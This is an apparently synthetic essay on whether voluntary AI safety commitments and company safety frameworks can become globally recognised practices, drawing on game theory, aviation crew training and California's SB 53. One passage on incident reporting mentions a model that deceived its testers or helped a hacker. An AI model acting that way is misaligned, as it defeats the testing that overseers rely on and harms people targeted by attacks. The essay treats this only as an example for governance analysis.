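# Why voluntary industry commitments may not produce globally recognised AI safety practices

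## Voluntary commitments and what global recognition would require

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by artificial intelligence companies to test, secure and report on their systems in certain ways. No law requires companies to make them. Since 2023, governments have collected such promises at the White House, through the G7 and at a summit in Seoul, and about a dozen companies have added longer policies of their own. Most of the promises concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. People disagree about whether such promises can give developers around the world a common set of safety practices or will only lead to more company policies.

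### What a developer promises

A developer sets out its detailed promises in a safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the start-up Magic's AGI Readiness Policy. Many of these documents centre on what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an if-then commitment, in which the developer promises to add stated safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated level of capability or risk, known as the threshold.

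For biological weapons, for example, OpenAI's staff first write a threat model, which describes how someone could use an AI system to cause severe harm, and derive a threshold from it. An AI model reaches OpenAI's High level when it could give a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Staff then test the model. If it reaches High, OpenAI promises not to deploy it until the risks are "sufficiently minimized", a phrase excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. At a higher level, Critical, OpenAI also promises safeguards during development.

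OpenAI wrote that threshold and judges when the risk has shrunk enough, but this does not make its promise empty. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models, either because the models had triggered early-warning tests or because the developers could not rule out that further testing would show a model over a threshold. METR counted twelve companies with a published framework by December 2025.

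### The three founding texts

The Biden administration announced the first set of commitments on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies would have internal and external testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share safety information, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), reward people who report flaws, help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do. The other two promises, on research into societal risks and on AI for problems such as cancer and climate change, read more like statements of intent. Where the text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than any released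 at the time. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The text provides no penalty for a breach, and nobody had settled who would audit the companies or hold them to account when the pledges were announced, as the Associated Press noted in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023). American law may still provide a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks a promise to consumers. A lawyer's commentary, Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"*, argues that this power covers the White House pledges despite their loose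 wording, because the FTC considers the overall impression on an ordinary consumer. The FTC has already brought numerous cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary schemes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

The FTC's authority over deceptive practices has survived a change of administration. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the federal AI Action Plan as preserving that authority while limiting some theories of enforcement. But the authority probably fits some promises much better than others. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that liability ordinarily requires a material promise likely to mislead reasonable consumers. A promise to label synthetic images might qualify, but it is harder to argue that anyone picks a chatbot because its maker tested it for radiological risks. Consumers outside the United States would also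 need a regulator with a similar power.

The G7 governments wrote the next text, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, which was published on 30 October 2023 and lists eleven actions. These largely overlap with the White House promises, but the additions include support for international technical standards and protection of personal data and intellectual property. The code has no fixed list of founding companies, and any organisation may endorse it. The developer Inflection AI did so immediately in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, arguing that the code would extend the White House promises beyond the United States. The G7 offered the code as "voluntary guidance" while governments work out something more durable, and left each jurisdiction free to implement it in its own way.

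An organisation that breaches the Hiroshima code can lose its place on a web page that lists participants. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a reporting scheme in which participants answer a set of questions every year and attest that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that the links work. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, they do not assess the substance of the answers, though they may delist an organisation found to have acted out of line with its report. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version when the OECD (2026) launched it in May, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and a preparatory school.

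The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, deal most directly with severe risk. Sixteen companies from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China agreed to them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains no penalty, no outside judge and no procedure for removing a signatory. Six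 signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, still had no framework when the non-profit METR compiled its undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

### From a company's habit to a legal duty

Promising to do something does not make it an established practice, and practices differ in how binding they are. A company's habit is whatever its own staff do, and the company can drop it without asking anyone. An industry best practice is a way of doing a task that practitioners across the field widely accept as the one to follow. No formal decision establishes a best practice, so people can disagree about whether one exists yet. A formal standard is a written specification that a recognised standards organisation adopts on a specific date through a set procedure. World Trade Organization rules, for instance, require such a body to first give interested parties in other member countries 60 days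 to comment, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. Companies may still ignore a formal standard unless a law or a contract binds them to it. A legal duty is compulsory, and an authority can punish a company that fails to comply.

Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. A voluntary best practice can therefore acquire legal weight before any legislature acts.

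Crew resource management, which teaches airline crews to speak up, listen and share out the work, went from a voluntary practice to a legal duty in about fifteen years. In 1979 researchers at a NASA workshop attributed the human errors in most air crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. United Airlines had lost an aircraft in 1978, in a crash that investigators blamed partly on a captain who did not accept input from his junior crew. In 1981 the airline began the first comprehensive American programme of this training. By 1986 a growing number of airlines in the United States and abroad ran their own courses, according to Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*. In 1990 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, offered airlines more freedom in designing their training if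 they included crew resource management.

The larger carriers had adopted crew resource management training voluntarily, but the FAA expected that some operators, particularly smaller ones, would not, so it made the training compulsory in *Air Carrier and Commercial Operator Training Programs* (1995). Accident investigators had recommended such training after a 1987 crash that killed 156 people. The current rule, *Crew and dispatcher resource management training* in the Code of Federal Regulations, prohibits the airlines it covers from using a pilot, flight attendant or dispatcher who has not completed an approved course. The FAA relied on its own guidance and on programmes that airlines already ran, without waiting for a formal standard, so a practice does not have to pass through every stage.

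Two details complicate this success story. First, Helmreich and colleagues wrote that American courses "did not export well", because they urged junior crew to question the captain, and that advice often had little effect in countries where subordinates defer to leaders. Even in the United States, a course bought from another airline had less effect than one a carrier had built around its own operations. Second, nobody could show from accident rates that the training made flying safer, because accidents are too rare and the courses too varied, so researchers had to rely on observed behaviour and pilots' attitudes. An industry can recognise a practice, and a government can require it, on evidence well short of proof that it works.

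### Four tests for global recognition

"Globally recognised" needs a definition that someone could apply to a particular AI safety practice, such as testing before release whether a model can help people make biological weapons. Four criteria are enough to define it.

1. Developers mean the same thing by it. Early airline courses shared a name and little else: in one widely used exercise, pilots ranked supplies for survival on the moon, while some programmes had crews rehearse whole flights in a simulator. If two AI developers both report red-teaming, the word has to stand for comparable work.

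2. Most frontier developers in most relevant countries follow it. The relevant countries are those where companies build frontier models, above all the United States and China. Following means doing, and a signature does not count. A few holdouts are compatible with recognition, but a practice universal in California and unknown in Beijing fails.

3. Someone other than the developer can check it. FAA officials approve each airline's training programme. In trade law the general term is conformity assessment, which includes laboratory tests and certification by an outside body. The OECD's review of Hiroshima reports stops well short of this, and Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of whether developers comply with their safety frameworks.

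4. Someone keeps it up to date. The UN's aviation agency issued ICAO's *Human Factors Training Manual* (1998) with a page for recording amendments, which it announces regularly in its journal. Anthropic has kept its own framework current, with nine versions between September 2023 and the latest in METR's *Published company policies*, but those revisions bind no other company. The White House commitments now sit on an archived website marked "frozen in time", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as their examples of the state of the art.

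A practice can pass some of these tests and fail others. Because the tests measure only recognition, passing all four would not make a practice good, as the airline evidence suggests.

### The claim in dispute

The criticism at issue here is that voluntary commitments are not enough on their own to get AI safety practices to pass all four tests. Evidence that a pledge did some good doesn't refute this claim, because a pledge could fall short of that result and still lead a company to hold back a dangerous model or give legislators a draft to work from. A single broken promise doesn't prove the claim either, since a practice can survive a few violators. The claim would be refuted by a safety practice that passes all four tests with no law or enforcing body behind it.

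Many people who welcome the commitments accept that they are not enough. The White House presented its own as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. At Seoul the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, called the new promises an important step but said they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Much of the disagreement is about what must come next and how soon.

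The hardest part of weighing the evidence will be deciding whether voluntary commitments produced a practice on their own. Companies make these commitments with legislators watching, and Wildeford counts the implied threat of public anger and government action among the reasons they work at all. If a practice spreads under such a threat, people will disagree about whether the commitment or the threat caused it. California's Senate Bill 53 has since made this harder to judge by requiring large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Any convergence among those developers from then on is weak evidence for what voluntary commitments can do alone, even if the law's drafters took the idea from the commitments.

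## The case that voluntary commitments leave safety practice fragmented

Critics of voluntary commitments expect them to lead to fragmentation, in which developers or countries follow different safety practices that outsiders cannot compare. They argue that each developer defines safety for itself, tests its own models and judges the results. Precautions take time and money, so a developer that skips them gains an advantage over its rivals, and nobody, they say, can compel the companies to agree on one practice.

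### The four steps and who defends them

Other companies, like OpenAI, judge themselves against thresholds they set. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, finds the voluntary system circular throughout, because companies define what safety means, check themselves against that definition and interpret the results. Two companies could do this honestly and still end up with different practices. A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI serious efforts, but notes that each company sets its own thresholds and decides how transparent to be.

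Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US communications regulator who writes for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, made the same complaint about the pact that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he says the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had already stressed the need to make AI companies consider the public interest in their decisions in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), published in September.

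Precautions cost a company more than the wages of the people who run the tests. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model's computing power. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping a safety guarantee in 2026, when it questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

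The policy researcher Akash Wasil described this pressure soon after Anthropic published its first safety framework. Wasil's *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI* (2023) gives a hypothetical case in which a test reveals that Company A has a dangerous model, and the company needs two years to work out how to control it. Company B is only two months behind, so Company A feels pressure to break its own policy and carry on. The engineering professor Philippe Fauchet makes a similar point in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026): "Voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them." Fauchet applies this to countries too, arguing that American guardrails would achieve little if China and Europe followed different rules or none.

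A regulator could prevent fragmentation by holding every company to the same rule, but voluntary commitments have no regulator behind them. In *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*, written just after the 2024 Seoul summit, the American non-profit Center for AI Safety accepted safety frameworks as one useful layer of defence. But it objected that companies can violate them without serious repercussions, and that the pursuit of profit can erode safety practices even where intentions are good. The article cites Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members who had concluded that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves.

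Others have since discussed the point about enforcement. Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, argue in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) that accountability remains voluntary until someone turns principles into enforceable obligations. Brookings' later *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) calls the result of voluntary compliance "only a suggestion, not a standard". Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) is more open to self-regulation, provided that binding enforcement or federal oversight backs it.

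Thomas counts antitrust law as one of the obstacles to companies settling on one practice among themselves, because rivals that agree to hold back their products may be breaking it.

Rost also tries to measure how weak the voluntary system is. The paper rates six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and the US rules for medical devices, against six requirements from political theory. Voluntary commitments come last, failing on legitimacy, accountability, resilience and non-domination (the ability of affected people to contest a decision). No other arrangement fails on more than one requirement. Rost was the only rater, and warns that the comparison can't separate the effects of weak institutions from those of very capable AI, because frontier models involve both.

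That warning barely weakens the critics' case, since they blame the weak institutions anyway. A bigger problem is that some of the ratings follow almost entirely from the definitions. To meet the accountability criterion, an arrangement must include a body that can impose consequences, and a voluntary commitment lacks one by design. The ratings establish that enforcement is missing, but the critics need an account of incentives to show how developers behave without it.

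### Why two developers both choose the lax practice

Suppose only two developers build frontier models. Each chooses between a strict practice, such as three months of testing before every release, and a lax one. The numbers below represent how well each developer does overall, including what it gains from a safer industry.

| A developer's own result | If the other is strict | If the other is lax |
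|---|---|---|
| If it is strict | 3 | 1 |
| If it is lax | 4 | 2 |

If the other developer is strict, a developer gets 4 by being lax and 3 by being strict. If the other is lax, it gets 2 by being lax and 1 by being strict. Being lax is better by one point in both cases, so both developers choose it and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A joint promise to be strict does not help, because it does not change any of the four payoffs.

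A penalty changes the payoffs. Suppose a developer that has promised to be strict loses 4 points whenever someone proves it was lax, and let *p* be the chance of proof. Laxity now brings an average of 4 − 4*p* against a strict rival and 2 − 4*p* against a lax one. Strictness brings 3 and 1 respectively, so it is the better choice in both cases when *p* is greater than one in four.

More generally, to deter laxity, the penalty multiplied by the chance of proof has to exceed the one point a developer gains by being lax. A penalty of 2 would need a better than even chance of proof, and a penalty of 1 or less would never be enough. Of the three founding texts, only the Hiroshima code has a sanction, which is the loss of a place on a web page. Loose wording also lowers the chance that anyone can prove a breach.

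Taken literally, the game ends with both developers being lax, so their practices are uniform. To explain fragmentation, critics have to bring back the developers' freedom to define safety for themselves, which lets them be lax in different ways. One developer may cut its testing time while another keeps the tests and raises its threshold, and both can still report that they followed their frameworks. Precaution is then low and also differs from company to company.

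The table also assumes that both developers would rather be strict together than lax together, which isn't obvious. In the simplified race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who act unsafely earn 2 points each per round, while two who act safely earn 1. Over a whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Two safe players therefore do better only if the risk of disaster is above about 13%. Below that level, the players share no interest in safety that a pledge could help them pursue, even if the race puts people outside it in serious danger.

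### When an agreement enforces itself

Some practices work differently. Suppose the two developers need a common way to record test results, but each has its own format, A or B. The first number in each cell is Developer 1's result and the second is Developer 2's.

| | Developer 2 uses A | Developer 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 uses A | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Developer 1 uses B | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

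Developer 2 would have preferred that both use B. But once they have agreed on A, switching alone would lower its payoff from 2 to 1, so it stays. Developer 1 has even less reason to switch. A voluntary agreement is therefore enough to keep both on A, without inspections or fines.

If the developers can't talk to each other, each may choose its own format most of the time. In the equilibrium where neither can do better by changing how often it chooses each format, each chooses its own two times in three. They then end up with different formats in five cases out of nine and average about 1.7 points each, less than the 2 that either would get by accepting the other's format. Fragmentation can therefore persist even when no developer benefits from it, and in this case a summit or an industry forum can end it just by bringing the companies together.

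*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety scenarios built on game theory, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and standard-setting as a coordination game. It classifies adopting safe practices as a stag hunt, which falls between the two. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to be strict if it can count on the other to be strict, but doesn't want to be strict alone. The game in the first table becomes a stag hunt if the reward for being the only lax developer falls from 4 to 2.5. A developer facing a strict rival then does better by being strict (3 against 2.5), while a developer facing a lax rival still does better by being lax (2 against 1). In that case, a credible promise can be enough to make both developers strict and keep them strict. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders of voluntary commitments is about whether this reward is closer to 4 or to 2.5.

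### Which practices are costly and which need only coordination

Agreeing on shared test formats is close to a pure coordination problem. The July Brookings commentary notes that AI companies are already standardising how models connect to outside tools (the Model Context Protocol) and how AI agents communicate with one another (the Agent-to-Agent Protocol). Companies have their own reasons to adopt such protocols, because a product that can't connect to others is worth less. A common format for reporting biological-risk tests would similarly let outside evaluators reuse their tools and readers compare results. However, a format doesn't settle how long to test or which score should block a release. Longer tests and stricter thresholds cost money, and a company can fill in a shared form perfectly after a very short test.

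Incident reports combine both problems. Developers have good reason to agree on a form and a place to send it, but each would prefer to read the others' reports without filing its own. Every developer learns from a report of a model that deceived its testers or helped a hacker, while the company that files the report faces embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. Companies are therefore likely to agree fairly easily on what a report looks like, but to be much slower to file the serious ones.

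AI developers have a commercial reason to secure their model weights, but only up to a point. Weights are very expensive to develop, so basic protection against theft benefits a developer whatever its rivals do, and no pledge is needed. Very strict security slows down the developer's own researchers, while other people would bear most of the harm if a criminal group used the stolen model against them. Each company would therefore prefer to leave any security beyond what its own business needs to the others.

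Delaying a release fits the prisoner's dilemma best. A delay benefits everyone whom a dangerous model might harm, but only the developer bears the loss, and its customers may move to a rival in the meantime. The developer stands to lose more when its rival is close behind. Company A in Wasil's example would lose little by pausing for two months if Company B were three years behind.

The critics' argument therefore gives reason to expect voluntary agreement to fail on delays and the most demanding security measures, where developers have to give something up, but not on formats and definitions. Success with test formats is thus weak evidence that developers will keep a promise to halt. Delays and demanding security are also the practices that matter most once a model has turned out to be dangerous.

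### What could make the strict practice pay

Liability works like the penalty in the example. A commentary in Tech Policy Press supported the 2023 White House promises partly because companies that test their systems and report on them will produce extensive documentation, which the FTC can use as evidence in its oversight. In the game's terms, making the promise raises the chance of proof.

Thomas replies that liability is weakest for the worst risks, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If its model causes a catastrophe, it will go bankrupt long before it has compensated the victims, and it knows this beforehand, so it discounts the danger. Courts could impose heavy damages for near misses instead, but somebody would first have to define a near miss in law and then keep updating the definition as the technology changes. Insurance has limits too. Thomas notes that the entire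 pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and the US government insures losses above that.

Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, doubts that the agency will act independently. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she advises scepticism about the FTC's investigation of AI companies because its current chair has said that the president alone decides what the agency does. She also calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", citing social media. That history is a fair warning about incentives, but the parallel is loose because social media companies never published thresholds at which they would stop.

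One reader of the Center for AI Safety article, who claimed experience with voluntary commitments in other industries, objected that companies suffer serious consequences for breaking such commitments. They look hypocritical to the public, regulators and their own employees, and a listed company may face claims that it misled its shareholders. The reader added that large organisations find it easy to create teams and procedures but much harder to change them afterwards.

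This damage to reputation could well reduce the reward for being the only lax developer from 4 to below 3. When every developer is lax, none of their reputations suffers much by comparison, so the reward stays at roughly the 2 shown in the bottom corner of the table. If so, reputation can keep a strict practice in place after everyone has adopted it, but is a poor way of getting them to adopt it. It also offers little protection when several companies relax their policies at about the same time.

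Customers might reward safety directly. Another commentary in Tech Policy Press cites a global survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI, and argues that independent evaluation would build their confidence. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company supplies a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, which is the opposite of a race to the bottom. However, the supplier may invest too little because it is not fully paid for the benefits its safety work creates for others.

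Frontier developers are in the supplier's position whenever other businesses build on their models. How much those businesses will pay for safety depends partly on who would be harmed. A bank will notice if its chatbot insults people or gets facts wrong, and will pay to avoid that. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model whose developer tested more thoroughly whether it could help someone make biological weapons, since most of the harm from an attack would fall on other people.

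Developers also face one another again with each new generation of models, and a company that is lax today can expect its rivals to be lax tomorrow. Suppose each developer stays strict until the other is caught being lax, and is lax from then on. Let *w* be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to this one. A developer gets 3 every round by staying strict, or 4 once and then 2 every later round by being lax, so staying strict is at least as good if *w* is at least one half. If the breach takes two rounds to notice, the lax developer gets 4 twice, and *w* must be at least about 0.71 for staying strict to be as good.

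Repeating the game can therefore have the same effect as a regulator's penalty in the single game, if developers can see what their rivals are doing and care enough about later rounds. Critics who believe that companies are racing towards a decisive breakthrough doubt that developers care enough, because a developer that thinks its next model could win the race outright has little reason to worry about the round after it.

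A shared danger could also restrain the companies. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate below full speed. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

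The firms race when the risk of disaster is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At risk levels in between, both are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, much as in a stag hunt. For two firms that are level with each other and with safety research, racing becomes worse than keeping pace with that research once the risk exceeds the profit growth they would give up by slowing down. For example, if racing raised both firms' profits by 10% a year and keeping pace raised them by 5%, racing would become the worse option at a disaster risk of about 5% a year. Racing would still be stable at that point, and would remain so until the risk was higher.

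Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Outside checks on unreleased AI systems would therefore help even if nobody could impose a fine. The firms they model also consider only their own lost profits when weighing the risk of a disaster. Restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted everyone else's losses. When they don't, a risk that the public would find intolerable can be too small to stop them from racing.

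## The case that shared practice has to start with voluntary commitments

Defenders of voluntary commitments disagree with the critics mainly about what should come first. They think companies have to try out safety practices before legislators make any of them compulsory, because nobody yet knows which ones work.

During the Paris summit in February 2025, the forecaster Peter Wildeford said that pledges were a better starting point than critics allow, but expected that stronger measures would soon be necessary. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries at least as much about the government as about AI companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls the September 2026 White House pact a positive step in many ways because it charts a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia,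 OpenAI and xAI signed the pact, which centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

The companies tend to present their promises as groundwork for law. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments among the "building blocks" the United States already has. Most large developers also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It has working groups on biological, cyber and nuclear risks, and another on safety frameworks, where members can compare their practices.

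### Why a rule can come too early

Legislators who want to turn a safety practice into a legal test have to know what to measure. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. The Seoul signatories allowed for this: in the text kept by AGORA, they say their approaches may change with the "evolving state of the science", and promise to explain any change publicly. Wildeford adds that researchers do not yet understand many of the harms well, and that safeguards are as immature as the tests.

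A legal definition of a frontier model could go out of date. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill that members of the US House drafted in July 2026, defines one as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The amount of computing used is fairly easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computing power, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. As computing gets cheaper, unremarkable models could also end up above it. A company can correct a bad threshold in its own policy within weeks, whereas Congress would have to amend the law, unless it had given an agency the power to change the number.

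Wildeford's own examples of regulation gone wrong support caution about regulation in general more than the claim that AI testing is too immature to be written into law. Reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act sometimes take more than four or five years and have held up clean energy projects. He also thinks driverless cars are probably already safer than human drivers, yet regulators have been slow to allow them onto the roads. These rules are arguably too slow or too strict, but the people who wrote them could measure pollution and count crashes.

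A law also doesn't have to specify particular tests. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a safety framework but leaves much of its content to the developer. The state of the science is therefore a good reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a much weaker one for having no statute.

### Expertise and speed

Developers can run an unreleased model as often as they like, with its safeguards removed, and their engineers know how to get the best performance out of it. An official who sees only the finished product lacks both that access and that expertise. The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023) welcomed the White House pledges partly because they brought government together with industry experts.

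OpenAI's blueprint complicates this argument by crediting the federal government with capabilities that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, a tester needs to know which steps real attackers find hard, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. Neither companies nor governments can write a good test alone, so developers have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, evaluate models before release.

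Expertise also brings a conflict of interest, since the people who know most about a test also know how to pass it with little effort. Cofone (2026) warns in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* that AI providers, rather than regulators, increasingly set the standards for their own systems. Defenders can reply that developers should write the first draft and let outsiders check the results, but whether that works depends on who the outsiders are and how much they can see.

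Londoño has made the same point against the government. An executive order of June 2026 set up what Liu (2026) describes as the first federal review framework for frontier models. Participation is voluntary. When the news site Axios reported that the White House would not publish the updated framework, Londoño objected in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026) that outsiders would not know which companies it covered, who evaluated the models or what criteria they used. He also asked whether a lab that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model. He did not answer that question and wanted Congress to take over. His objection to secrecy applies equally to a company that tests its own model and publishes only the conclusion.

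Speed is an easier argument for defenders of voluntary commitments to make. The Center for Data Innovation argued that governments and companies can create and refine pledges much faster than laws, and eight more companies joined the White House commitments within two months of the first seven. Putting the promises into practice takes longer. The Seoul signatories gave themselves about nine months to publish a framework, and some missed the deadline. Because pledges are quick to revise, a company can also loosen its policy as easily as tighten it.

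### What companies can learn from different practices

When every developer has its own framework, defenders of voluntary commitments see a set of experiments where critics see fragmentation. A year after the White House pledges, several people told Transformer that such commitments let policymakers see prototypes of possible policies in action (*AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*). Wildeford considers this step crucial because a voluntary trial can provide evidence that a rule is workable and won't backfire.

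However, experiments are useful only if someone can compare the results. Suppose one developer has biologists question its model for a week, while another watches novices attempt a laboratory task with its model's help. Both report that their model is below the threshold. Because the models differ as well as the tests, nobody can tell which test is better without running both on the same model. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that outsiders knew neither the results of the companies' red-teaming nor exactly what the testers were looking for.

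Someone also has to choose the better test and get others to use it. Companies left to themselves have a reason to copy whichever test is cheapest. The FAA could make crew training compulsory for airlines that had not adopted it. The Frontier Model Forum has no comparable power because, according to Lawfare, it lacks statutory authority and compulsory membership.

Defenders have a partial answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents, which would make results easier to compare. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that labs could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models jointly and pooling resources, but sees antitrust law as an obstacle to this collaboration too. If so, a government that wants companies to learn from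 one another voluntarily may first have to tell them which kinds of cooperation are legal.

Even with comparable tests, companies rarely find out whether they set a threshold in the right place. A model that passes and causes no disaster may still have been unsafe. Wildeford acknowledges that we may not be able to learn from AI failures in the usual way. His example of the usual way is the Austin Dam in Pennsylvania, which collapsed in 1911, killed 78 people and led directly to the state's first dam safety law. A global AI failure might leave nobody able to improve the rules.

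The dam example also fits poorly with the claim that shared practice *has* to start with voluntary commitments. By Wildeford's account, a disaster led to that law, and no pledge had spread through the industry first. A more defensible claim is that voluntary trials give legislators something to work from before a disaster happens.

### How the safety framework became a legal duty

Wildeford expects AI safety practices to develop much as crew training did in aviation, but with a broad promise to governments as an extra step between one company's policy and industry best practice. The safety framework has gone through most of these steps, although their order doesn't show that each one caused the next.

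Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, giving other companies a public example of if-then commitments. By September 2024, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had also published relatively detailed frameworks, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). With three versions to compare, readers could begin to separate the general idea from one company's preferences.

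Anthropic probably influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but there were other possible influences. Governments and companies had explored similar ideas at the British AI safety summit in November 2023, as did scientists at a meeting in March 2024. The two companies might have written something similar even if Anthropic had published nothing.

The Seoul promise of May 2024 added more companies and a deadline, and there is much better evidence that it caused companies to act. Wildeford lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 among those that released frameworks around the Paris summit, when the promise fell due. Five companies with such different businesses are unlikely to have picked the same few weeks by chance. Enthusiasm for safety at the summit cannot explain the timing either, since the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that speakers in Paris emphasised the benefits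 of AI over its risks. But the British and South Korean governments had organised the promise, so its success is better evidence for voluntary commitments with government backing than for what companies would do unprompted.

The idea also reached companies that had not signed at Seoul. In December 2024 a Chinese think tank announced a set of commitments by Chinese companies that strongly resembles the Seoul text, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

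Senate Bill 53 then made the practice a legal duty for large frontier developers in California, and New York and the EU adopted related rules. Unlike a voluntary commitment, the California law covers companies that never signed anything, and a company can't abandon the practice simply by changing its mind. Officials still have to decide how to apply the law, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

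The companies' frameworks very probably shaped what the law requires. Legislators could ask for a kind of document that several large developers already produced, which made the duty easier to describe and harder for those developers to call impossible. It is less clear that the frameworks made legislators want to act. On Wildeford's account, legislators step in when voluntary practice falls short, so the pledges may have contributed to the law partly by falling short.

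The dates also suggest that governments did not simply adopt practices companies had already developed. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day of the Seoul announcement, when most of the signatories had yet to publish a framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes the emerging consensus on frontier AI to a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". It also finds that countries and American states still disagree on key definitions, so even the practices that became law take different forms in different jurisdictions.

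### Whether pledges delay legislation

A government that has just collected promises from companies can say it has dealt with the problem. In the summer of 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee planned to consider frontier AI legislation within weeks. At the end of September, the companies signed the Joint Commitment at the White House, and Duball reported that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

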